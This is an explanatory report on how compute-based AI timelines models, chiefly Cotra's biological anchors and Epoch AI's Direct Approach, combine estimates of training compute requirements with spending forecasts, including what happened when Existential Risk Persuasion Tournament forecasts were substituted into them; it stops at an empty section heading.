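# How forecasts of AI compute requirements and AI spending depend on each other in timelines models

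## How a compute-based AI timelines model works

An AI timelines model uses estimates of several inputs to calculate, for each year, the probability that a given kind of AI will have arrived. The kind of AI is usually transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many of these models treat computation as the bottleneck. Developers train modern AI systems by having a computer work through an enormous number of examples and adjust the system a little as it goes. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which costs money. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

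A forecaster using a compute-based model estimates how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, and how many FLOP somebody will be able and willing to buy in each future year. The first estimate draws on neuroscience and machine learning, and the second on company budgets and chip prices. It may be a mistake to take the two estimates from different people and combine them afterwards, even though the evidence for them is so different, because what a company will pay for a training run presumably depends partly on what it expects to get out of it.

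### The equation

The supply of computation in a given year is a product of three factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Spending here means the dollars a developer pays for computation in the year's most expensive single training run, which is much less than a company's whole AI budget. The last factor is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If 2030 methods need only a quarter of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed for the same result, each FLOP bought in 2030 counts as four. A $100 million run at 10^18 FLOP per dollar then buys 10^26 FLOP, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

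The compute requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated base year. The model's forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches this requirement. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, describes the same point in dollars, as when AI labs can afford the training.

Some models treat algorithmic progress as lowering the compute requirement each year instead of increasing the effective compute available. The result is the same either way, but anyone who combines several people's forecasts in one model should check which convention each forecast uses, since it is easy to count the same progress twice.

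### Cotra's biological anchors report

The usual example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra circulated as a draft in 2020. Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In an interview with Daniel Filan, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. For the calculation, she narrowed this to a single trained model, many copies of which would together have that effect. She then estimated when the computation to train it would become affordable, and used that date as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. The real date could be earlier, if a collection of specialised models had the same effect, or later, if developers could afford the computation but lacked suitable training data.

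Cotra estimated the compute requirement using six "anchors", each a different way of deriving a number of FLOP from biology. Most start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the brain and extrapolated from existing machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train it. These anchors differ in how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be a second for guessing the next word and months for a research project. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI gives their central values as about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. The genome anchor is based on a model with the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, which gives about 10^33 FLOP. The lifetime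 anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while growing to adulthood. This is only about 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra raised it to about 10^28, partly to account for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. The evolution anchor is the total computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

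Cotra told Filan that the result spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She also called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received was about them.

Cotra gave less weight to the low end of the range of compute requirements because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. If a million dollars were enough to train one, she reasoned, somebody would very likely have done it already; at $30 billion she was indifferent. Her estimate of the requirement therefore already uses past spending as evidence of which requirements are still plausible. Her forecast of future spending is a separate input.

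That input sits with the others on the affordability side. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, set most of them out next to other people's forecasts. These are the main values, with growth rates converted to orders of magnitude per year:

| Input | Cotra's value | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
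| Spending in 2025 | $1 billion | |
| Growth of spending | doubles every 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the largest country's GDP, itself growing 3% a year | 0.01 once reached |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | |
| Growth of FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years, up to 10^24 | 0.12 |
| Algorithmic progress | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 0.09 to 0.15 |

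Epoch AI reports a spending doubling time of two years and the table lists 2.5 years, but both figures come from Cotra. As Hadshar explains, Cotra argues that spending will double every two years from 2025 to 2040 and grow more slowly after that. The model uses a single doubling time of 2.5 years for the whole period.

With these inputs, the model gives a probability of about 8% that the computation is affordable by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra's stated median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

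When Cotra announced the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the input parameters were not well established. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending, and it disagrees with her on those inputs. All these numbers are now out of date, and their record is discussed later in this report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rates the spending and hardware forecasts as pretty close and the forecast of algorithmic progress as far too low.

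### One date worked by hand

The full model runs this calculation over a distribution of compute requirements, but calculating a single date takes only a few lines. The arithmetic is easiest in orders of magnitude, because multiplication then becomes addition.

In 2025, spending $1 billion (10^9 dollars) at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar (about 10^17.6) buys a training run of about 10^26.6 FLOP. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out any algorithmic gain between 2020 and 2025.

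The central value of the middle neural network anchor, 3 × 10^34 or about 10^34.5, is a reasonable requirement to use for a median date because the halfway point of Cotra's whole distribution falls within that anchor. With that requirement, the gap is 34.5 minus 26.6, or 7.9 orders of magnitude.

In Cotra's inputs, spending and FLOP per dollar each double every 2.5 years. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so each grows by 0.12 orders of magnitude per year. Her halving times for algorithmic progress run from 2 to 3.5 years. Taking 2.5 as a fair value adds another 0.12, so the gap closes by 0.36 orders of magnitude per year.

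date = 2025 + gap ÷ (spending growth + hardware growth + algorithmic growth)

date = 2025 + 7.9 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2047

This is close to Cotra's published median, which is some reassurance that the short version keeps the main machinery of the long one.

In this formula, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the date by 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8 years. A tenfold cut in starting spending causes the same delay because it widens the gap by the same amount. A distribution of requirements 22 orders of magnitude wide therefore covers about sixty years of dates, even if all other inputs are fixed.

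The effect of changing the growth rates, by contrast, depends on the size of the gap, because the growth rates are in the divisor. If spending stays at $1 billion permanently, the sum of the growth rates falls to 0.24 and the date moves from 2047 to 2058. With the lifetime anchor's requirement of 10^28, the gap is only 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the same change delays the date by about two years.

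In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar gives three reasons: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of the chips' theoretical speed, where she had assumed a third. Together these changes come to almost one order of magnitude, which moves the forecast a little under three years earlier in the hand calculation. Her median moved by ten years, so most of that shift must have come from other changes.

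The straight-line formula eventually stops working because of the ceilings. In this example, spending reaches about $430 billion by 2047, which is very nearly the limit of 1% of American GDP if GDP starts from about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year. From then on, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 0.01 orders of magnitude per year, and the sum of the three rates drops to about 0.25. The straight-line formula therefore gives dates that are too early for the higher anchors.

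### Separate, joint and conditional forecasts

So far the requirement and the spending path have been two numbers that somebody supplies. There is more than one way to supply them.

A separate forecast covers only one input. For example, a forecaster might think that the compute requirement is equally likely to be low or high, and that spending is equally likely to grow fast or slowly. These two forecasts don't determine how likely a low requirement is to occur together with fast spending growth.

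A joint forecast gives a probability for each of the four combinations of compute requirement (low or high) and spending (fast or slow). In an invented example, a forecaster gives low and high requirements a 50% chance each, and does the same for fast and slow spending. If the forecaster regards the two inputs as unrelated, each combination gets 25%. But the forecaster might instead give 40% to a low requirement with fast spending, 40% to a high requirement with slow spending, and 10% to each of the other two. Both joint forecasts are consistent with the same separate forecasts, but the combination that produces the earliest dates, a low requirement with fast spending, has a probability of 25% in the first and 40% in the second.

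A conditional forecast is a forecast of one quantity given a stated value of another. If the requirement is low, the probability of fast spending is still 50% in the first joint forecast, but 80% in the second. The two quantities are dependent in the second forecast, because learning the requirement changes the forecast of spending. Their correlation is negative, because lower requirements go with higher spending. Conditional forecasts are often the practical way to build a joint forecast. A forecaster estimates how likely each requirement is, forecasts spending for each one, and multiplies the probabilities.

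Cotra's model makes its forecast of algorithmic progress, but not of spending, depend on the compute requirement. Each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on the total gain. Her reason, as Hadshar quotes it, was that a hypothesis on which the requirement is already very low should also leave less room to reduce it further. The low anchors therefore come with slower progress, which makes their forecasts later than they would otherwise be. All six anchors share one spending path, which Cotra worked out by supposing that a company already had the incentive of building a transformative model. In the model, developers spend $1 billion in 2025 and double their spending every 2.5 years, whether the true requirement is 10^28 FLOP or 10^41.

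### The question as commenters put it in 2023

The problem came up explicitly in 2023, in the comments on a post by Hadshar. She had been comparing Cotra's inputs with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, and the post gave her view of which were more plausible. The tournament had asked about chip prices, the cost of the largest training run and gains in algorithmic efficiency, but not about the compute requirement.

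One commenter objected that this left out the input that matters most, the compute requirement. The commenter wrote that changing only Cotra's requirement to something the commenter considered more reasonable would give a median of around 2030, while a more extreme distribution in the other direction could make the median arbitrarily late. Someone replied and agreed that the other inputs were negligible for a person with that view, but said they mattered for a person who shared Cotra's requirement, because the tournament's numbers moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

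In another reply, a commenter disputed even the concession, arguing that the compute requirement looked decisive to the first commenter only because the first commenter and Cotra more or less agreed about everything else. The reply added that the tournament's forecasters expected so little growth in spending that their numbers would noticeably delay the first commenter's date too. The hand calculation supports this. The tournament's starting level of spending is $35 million, 1.5 orders of magnitude below Cotra's $1 billion, and at Cotra's growth rates that difference alone delays the date by about four years, which is a lot for a median of 2030.

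But the same reply added that if the tournament's forecasters had accepted the commenter's low compute requirement, they would probably have forecast higher spending too.

This claim is about a conditional forecast, which the tournament had not collected. Its participants predicted spending in the world as they saw it, and if they thought transformative AI was far out of reach, their low figures may partly reflect that. Somebody who believes the compute requirement is low and copies those figures into a model could be building in an assumption they reject. They need the spending that the same forecasters would predict if told that the requirement is low. The reply included the word "probably" and no estimate of how much higher that spending would be. The discussion then turned to whether the tournament's spending numbers were too low to take seriously.

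## What happened when tournament forecasts were put into other people's models

The tournament that the 2023 commenters were arguing about is the clearest published case of separately made forecasts being combined in one calculation. Its organisers put the participants' forecasts into two timelines models and also asked the participants directly how likely transformative AI was. The calculated probabilities differ greatly from the ones the participants gave directly.

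### The tournament's questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The other 89 were experts on existential risk or a related subject, such as AI, nuclear weapons or biosecurity. Participants debated their forecasts in writing, in teams, and each team summarised its reasoning. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

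Three of the questions bear on the affordability side of a compute-based model:

- How much will developers spend on computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor at the same three dates?
- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, have improved by the end of 2024 and 2030, compared with the 2012 system AlexNet?

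Participants gave a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date. According to Hadshar, only 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters answered each question. Between 14 and 21 experts answered, and only five or six of them specialised in AI. The experts' spending forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after the discussions, while the superforecasters' rose slightly.

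The organisers did not ask about the compute requirement, or about spending conditional on it, but they did ask conditional questions on other topics, which participants could evidently answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (2023), superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they supposed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070.

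### The superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Hadshar kept Cotra's compute requirement and ceilings and replaced five other inputs with numbers derived from the tournament. The upper rows of the table are inputs and the lower rows are results.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (Cotra 2025, tournament 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
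| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar (Cotra 2025, tournament 2024) | 4 × 10^17, later 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Computation affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
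| Computation affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Computation affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The two sides differ most on spending. The superforecasters expect it to double every 8.4 years, which is growth of 0.036 orders of magnitude per year, compared with Cotra's 0.12. By 2050, the superforecasters' largest training run costs about $300 million, while Cotra's spending path has reached its ceiling of 1% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion.

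The superforecasters started with slightly cheaper computation than Cotra's 2020 figure and expected faster algorithmic progress, both of which should make the date earlier than Cotra's. Yet their median is still forty years later than Cotra's, and the hand calculation from the previous section helps explain why. A $35 million run at 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar is about 10^25.4 FLOP, which is 9.1 orders of magnitude short of the middle anchor's 10^34.5. The superforecasters' three growth rates add up to about 0.30 orders of magnitude per year, so the gap should close around 2056, only nine years after the date from Cotra's inputs.

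But Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms. For the middle anchor the limit is three orders of magnitude, which algorithmic progress reaches by about 2041 at the superforecasters' pace. After that, only spending and chip prices narrow the gap, at 0.11 orders of magnitude per year, which delays the date to about 2081. The full model gives 2090, presumably because it uses the whole distribution of requirements rather than a single value. At Cotra's own rates, progress wouldn't reach the limit until around 2050. The superforecasters never endorsed that limit, and someone who expects algorithms to improve at their pace might well expect a larger total gain too.

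This probably also explains why the outputs hardly changed when Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. She tried the longer time because progress on a narrow task such as image classification may be faster than progress towards transformative AI. In the hand calculation, the outputs don't change at all, because the slower rate still reaches the limit long before 2081.

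If only the two spending inputs change from Cotra's values, the hand-calculated date moves from 2047 to about 2066. Hadshar likewise found that spending growth was the biggest single cause of the difference in the full model.

Hadshar inferred the 8.4-year doubling time by drawing a smooth curve between the median spending forecasts for 2024 and 2050, two of the three dates the tournament asked about. That curve reaches only about $57 million in 2030, but the superforecasters' median for that year was $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million. One commenter projected the most aggressive version forward, got $140 million for 2032 and complained about how low it was, then withdrew the number after learning of the 2030 forecasts. The three medians imply that spending would double about every four years until 2030 and about every twelve or thirteen years after that. Cotra also reasoned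 that spending would grow quickly and then slow down, but at a far higher level.

This makes little difference to the median date, since the curve and the forecasts meet again in 2050. The years after 2050 are a larger concern because a median of 2090 depends on forty years of spending growth beyond the last date in the question. A modeller who extended the later, slower growth rate would get an even later median.

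The two outer columns also raise a problem of dependence. For the aggressive column, Hadshar used the participants' 5th percentile for chip prices and their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress, and she reversed all three for the conservative one. She treats the range between them as roughly a 90% interval for the median estimate. That would be about right if the three inputs moved together. If they are unrelated, the chance that all three fall in their most favourable 5% is one in 8,000, and the range is much too wide. Some participants argued for the opposite link, expecting spending to be lower if chips got cheaper and algorithms improved.

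The experts' numbers led to much the same outputs as the superforecasters', except that the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability by 2050. This was the only case in which tournament forecasts produced a higher probability than Cotra's.

### The same numbers in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI published an interactive timelines model called the Direct Approach in May 2023. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between training computation and an AI model's performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced three of the model's inputs with tournament forecasts. It kept Epoch's compute requirement, and it also kept Epoch's hardware assumptions because the tournament's chip-price question didn't correspond to any input in the model.

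| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth of spending, orders of magnitude per year | 0.13 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
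| Transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Hadshar averaged five runs because the model draws random samples. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals, yet their ranges for spending growth don't overlap. Spending growth again accounts for more of the difference than any other input, and the level of current spending hardly matters.

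Epoch's defaults extrapolate past trends and aren't anyone's considered forecast either. Epoch warned users not to read the results as its researchers' overall views. The comparison is therefore between a trend and a mixture. The superforecasters' part of that mixture gives very different dates depending on what it is combined with, 2065 here and about 2090 in Cotra's model, even though their spending forecasts were the same in both.

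### Calculated and direct answers

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the organisers asked for the probabilities of transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. They defined transformative AI as a scenario in which world GDP in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree.

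| Probability by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with Cotra's model | about 35% | |
| Calculated with the Direct Approach | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer, AGI | 13% | 25% |
| Direct answer, transformative AI | 3.75% | 16% |

One line in Hadshar's caveats lists the Direct Approach results as 35% and 46%, but her tables and a separate check both support a higher pair of figures.

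Combining the superforecasters' inputs with Cotra's compute requirement and the structure of her model gives about a 35% chance that the required computation will be affordable by 2070. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance. This suggests that superforecasters would reject Cotra's compute requirement, the structure of her model, or both.

One obvious possible explanation is that the superforecasters expect a higher compute requirement than Cotra does. With their inputs, the largest training run in 2070 uses about 10^33 FLOP of effective compute. For the model to give 3.75%, a forecaster would need to be about 96% sure that the requirement is higher than that, whereas Cotra's distribution puts the probability at only about 65%. If the superforecasters were that sure, the 2023 commenter was probably right that their low spending forecasts depend on this view.

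The gap has other possible causes, though, and they matter because some of them give no reason to revise the spending forecast.

Some superforecasters skipped the final survey, but this difference in who answered does not explain the results. When Hadshar recalculated Cotra's model using only the superforecasters who completed that survey, the result was still 35%. The same check on the Direct Approach gave 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts.

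Participants may have rejected the models altogether. Judging by the discussions during the tournament, Hadshar thought they were unlikely to accept either model's assumptions. A superforecaster could think that enough computation will be affordable by 2070 and still expect regulation, slow adoption or shortages of data to delay any effect on the economy. Cotra's model leaves out those delays, so its result should normally be higher than a direct forecast of the economic effect. Learning that the compute requirement is low might barely change such a superforecaster's spending forecast.

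The size and even the direction of the gap between Cotra's model and the superforecasters' direct answers depend on the event chosen for comparison. In odds, the 35% from Cotra's model is about 14 times the direct answer for transformative AI but less than four times the direct answer for AGI. On a third question, about when "advanced AI" would exist, the superforecasters gave 50% by 2060, which is higher than anything Cotra's model produces from their inputs for that date.

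The survey's definition of transformative AI required growth of 15% a year to actually happen, while Cotra's calculation stops at a model capable of causing the growth in her definition. Her definition calls for even faster growth than the survey's, so the survey didn't simply set a higher bar. The superforecasters thought AGI was more than three times as likely as the growth in the survey, so many of them presumably doubted that AGI would lead to it.

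Correcting for differences in the wording of the input questions mostly widens the gap, so those differences explain less of it than one might expect. The tournament asked for retail chip prices, without the discount that Cotra assumed for large companies. Some participants also used outdated price data; one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had. The spending question covered unreleased systems, but some participants argued for a lower forecast because the most expensive experiments might stay secret. Cotra expected unreleased training runs to cost two to eight times as much as published ones. Eight times $35 million is $280 million, close to her own conservative estimate of $300 million for 2025. Cheaper chips and higher spending would both raise the calculated probability, moving it further from 3.75%.

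The direct answers aren't very reliable either. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, which can't be right because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Experts gave 16% and 10%. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. For experts, those shares were 36% and 61%. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 35% and 3.75%, but they are a good reason not to tune a model to reproduce 3.75% exactly.

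The comparison shows that the combined calculation is not the superforecasters' view, but not which part of it they would change. Asking them how much would be spent in 2030 if 10^28 FLOP is enough would have largely settled this.

### A scenario that looks wrong on any reading

With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest training run reaches the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in about 2034 and costs roughly $72 million. This part of the combined calculation is hard to believe, whatever the superforecasters thought about the compute requirement.

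On the same assumptions about chips and algorithms, the decisive training run would have cost about $700 million in 2030, less than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. The scenario therefore requires every company and government to forgo transformative AI at that price and wait four years for the cost to fall by 90%. That could happen if nobody had any idea how close they were. Otherwise the spending path and the compute requirement are inconsistent, and the model combines them only because it applies the same spending path to every requirement.

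### Hadshar's own choice of inputs

Hadshar also published a personal selection from the two sets of forecasts, and noted that she had worked with the tournament's organisers since November 2022. She assumed spending of $650 million in 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central estimates, doubling every three years. She used newer data to estimate about 6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and assumed the price would halve every 2.6 years, the superforecasters' most aggressive figure. For algorithms, she shortened Cotra's halving times to between 1.3 and 2.3 years. She put little weight on the tournament's spending forecasts because the early ones already looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later reported that participants had also underestimated AI progress.

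With these inputs, Cotra's model gives a 53% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%. Hadshar declined to call this her own timeline, partly because she hadn't formed a view on the compute requirement.

That caution seems right, and it applies to the spending input as well as to the final answer. Hadshar slowed Cotra's spending growth partly because Cotra had assumed a clear incentive to build a transformative model, which Hadshar regarded as an upper bound rather than a median. The correction is sensible for a forecast of spending alone, but the incentive would probably become clear soonest if the compute requirement were low. If the incentive affects spending as much as Cotra supposed, a single compromise path for spending will be too slow for low requirements and too fast for high ones.

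### A checklist for mixed inputs

The following checks need only the published forecasts and the hand calculation, except for the last.

- Write down who supplied each input, including the ceilings and limits, which are easy to overlook. Look for numbers that their author chose to go with another number, as Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains went with her slower rate of progress.
- Write down what each forecaster was supposing. Cotra's spending path supposes that a company has a chance to build a transformative model, and the tournament's question supposes nothing of the kind.
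- Make the quantities comparable before drawing conclusions about beliefs. Retail and bulk prices differ by a factor of two or three, and a forecast for published training runs may leave out the most expensive one.
- Separate the numbers people gave from the ones a modeller inferred, and go back to the original dates where possible.
- Compare the model's result with the forecasters' direct answer, under more than one definition of the event. A close match is only weak reassurance, because a requirement that is too low and spending that is too low can cancel out.
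- Run the model backwards to find the compute requirement that would reproduce the direct answer. Then consider whether the forecasters could plausibly hold that view.
- Choose a low requirement and work out what the decisive training run would have cost a few years before the model's date. If several companies could easily have paid, the spending path is probably too low for that requirement.
- If the forecasters are still available, ask them for spending under two stated requirements, such as 10^28 and 10^35 FLOP. Similar answers would mean that the separate forecasts can go into one model as they are.

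## Reasons for linking low compute requirements to high spending, and reasons against

The tournament's organisers never asked for spending forecasts conditional on a compute requirement, so modellers have to rely on argument to decide the direction of the link. The commenter who raised the problem in 2023 expected a negative correlation, with lower requirements accompanying higher spending. That is probably right for spending roughly three to fifteen years ahead. The case is much weaker for next year's spending or for spending in the 2060s, and part of it depends on investors knowing what the forecaster knows.

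### Why low requirements might go with high spending

The most direct argument for the link is that a low compute requirement brings useful products sooner, and the revenue from them funds the next training run and attracts investors. Suppose a model is trained with 10^26 FLOP. If transformative AI needs 10^28 FLOP, the model is only two orders of magnitude short and can probably already do a good deal of paid work. If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, the model is nine orders of magnitude short and may have little practical use. This effect doesn't depend on anyone estimating the requirement.

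The strength of this effect depends on how closely the usefulness of smaller models tracks their distance from transformative AI. Software that writes code and advertisements could be very profitable even if transformative AI requires another ten orders of magnitude of compute. The argument also doesn't apply to models that already exist. People can see what those models do regardless of which requirement they believe in, so a low-requirement world and a high-requirement world start with the same products and diverge only as training runs get larger.

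A developer's willingness to spend also depends on how much of the profit it expects to keep. When Cotra discussed her spending forecast with Filan, she wanted to know how much of the benefit a developer would capture and how much would spill over to everyone else. A low compute requirement could shrink the developer's share, because many rivals can afford to copy a cheap training run. If five companies sell equally good models, competition pushes the price towards cost, and some of them may never earn back what they spent.

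Low requirements and high spending can also have a common cause. If deep learning improves predictably with more computation, forecasters will probably lower their estimates of the requirement, and companies will have a reason to pay for bigger training runs. Cotra's extrapolation, for example, drew on a 2020 study of language models with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). GPT-3 then extended the pattern to 175 billion, which also gave companies a reason to build larger models.

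A discovery in neuroscience, by contrast, could lower the compute requirement without giving AI companies any new evidence about whether larger models are profitable. Cotra's figure for the brain assumes that a synapse performs one to ten operations each time it fires. If the true number were a tenth of that, all her anchors would fall by an order of magnitude or more. A forecaster could still expect more revenue later, since the lower requirement would bring useful products sooner.

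The last reason for a link is that a forecaster who finds the evidence for a low requirement convincing will tend to expect investors to find it convincing too. This expectation is more reasonable when the evidence is a product that investors can try for themselves than when it is a long argument about the computation performed by evolution, which few of them will have read.

Cotra applied the same idea in reverse when she gave less weight to compute requirements so low that somebody should already have paid to meet them. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she overestimated how efficient markets are and was ruling out their view in advance. She partly agreed. But anyone who makes this objection has to explain why investors who have so far overlooked a cheap route to transformative AI would start paying for it soon. Growing sales could be the reason,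 because investors can notice them without understanding compute requirements. The explanation can't be that the evidence is obvious, since investors should then have acted on it already.

### Why the link might be weak or run the other way

If transformative AI requires less compute, developers can reach it with less spending. At Cotra's 2022 price of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and with no further algorithmic progress, 10^28 FLOP costs about $2.6 billion, while 10^35 FLOP costs about $26 quadrillion, a couple of hundred times the world's yearly economic output. If developers stopped once they had transformative AI, the most expensive training run ever might well be cheaper in the low-requirement world. But a timelines model uses spending in each year before transformative AI arrives, and spending could grow faster in those years even if it peaked lower. Developers also probably wouldn't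 stop there, since nobody knows exactly how much compute is required and a model trained with more than that is presumably worth more.

Cheaper training can also replace spending. A developer who wants a model of fixed quality and finds that training costs a tenth as much will spend a tenth as much. But if cheaper training opens up new uses, the developer may buy so much more that the total bill rises. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. In the simplest version, the quantity of effective compute that developers buy is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is its price, so:

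spending = price × quantity, which is proportional to p^(1 − ε)

Halving the price cuts spending by 29% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and raises it by 41% if the elasticity is 1.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that spending on computation for machine learning grew much faster over the previous decade than Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips. Falling prices didn't stop spending from rising, but demand was also growing for other reasons, so this doesn't establish a high elasticity. A low requirement also differs from a general fall in prices because it makes only one goal cheaper, and a developer who cares only about that goal will keep the savings.

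A high requirement might even lead to a larger budget. A technology company can pay for a $3 billion run itself, while a $300 billion run might need government funding. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that such a project could speed up the growth of training compute by two years. One extra order of magnitude causes a 2.8-year delay at Cotra's growth rates, so even a successful project would not fully offset a requirement ten times higher.

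This effect probably also occurs only within a range of requirements. Companies can reach 10^28 FLOP without public money, and no budget will reach 10^41 for decades. Government funding is most needed somewhere in between. Spending could be high for a low requirement, higher for a moderate one and low for an extreme one, and a single correlation would describe that pattern badly. But the commission wanted a race, and a government that wants to win one may step in even where companies could manage alone.

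All these arguments assume that the people paying have some idea of how much compute is required. If 10^28 FLOP is enough but everyone believes the number is 10^35, the true requirement can affect budgets only through what AI products can do. Cotra told Filan that a fuller version of her forecast would account for how things would look to the people deciding whether to spend a trillion dollars, in a world where a trillion dollars is enough. They might still be very uncertain, and she thought people were quite risk-averse with such sums. This kind of ignorance delays and weakens the link between low requirements and high spending, but doesn't reverse it.

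Some causes of spending are unrelated to the compute requirement. In 2022, Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become a little less likely because a market downturn had hit technology companies. Physical supply also affects spending. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that planned data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and that a network of sites across the United States might reach 2 × 10^30. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. If developers already buy everything the power supply allows, greater willingness to spend won't produce a larger run.

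These limits barely restrict the lowest requirements, though. A run of 10^28 FLOP is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and a lack of money would hardly prevent it either. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent a total of almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, several times the $2.6 billion that such a run costs at Cotra's price. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, the limits will bind for a long time, and investors' opinions matter less.

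Chip supply may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading developers may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. The industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

When chips are scarce, a low compute requirement can raise spending without raising the amount of FLOP bought. The 2026 essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that smarter models earn more from the same computation, so buyers will pay more for it. If a single H100-class chip could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current market rates for engineers, about 15 times the present spot price. The essay allows that millions of extra engineers might reduce what each one is worth.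 But if a low requirement raised both spending and chip prices tenfold, the extra spending would buy no additional FLOP, and the forecast date wouldn't change. A modeller who assumes higher spending for low requirements should therefore check whether the model's chip price also needs to rise.

### The tournament teams' reasons

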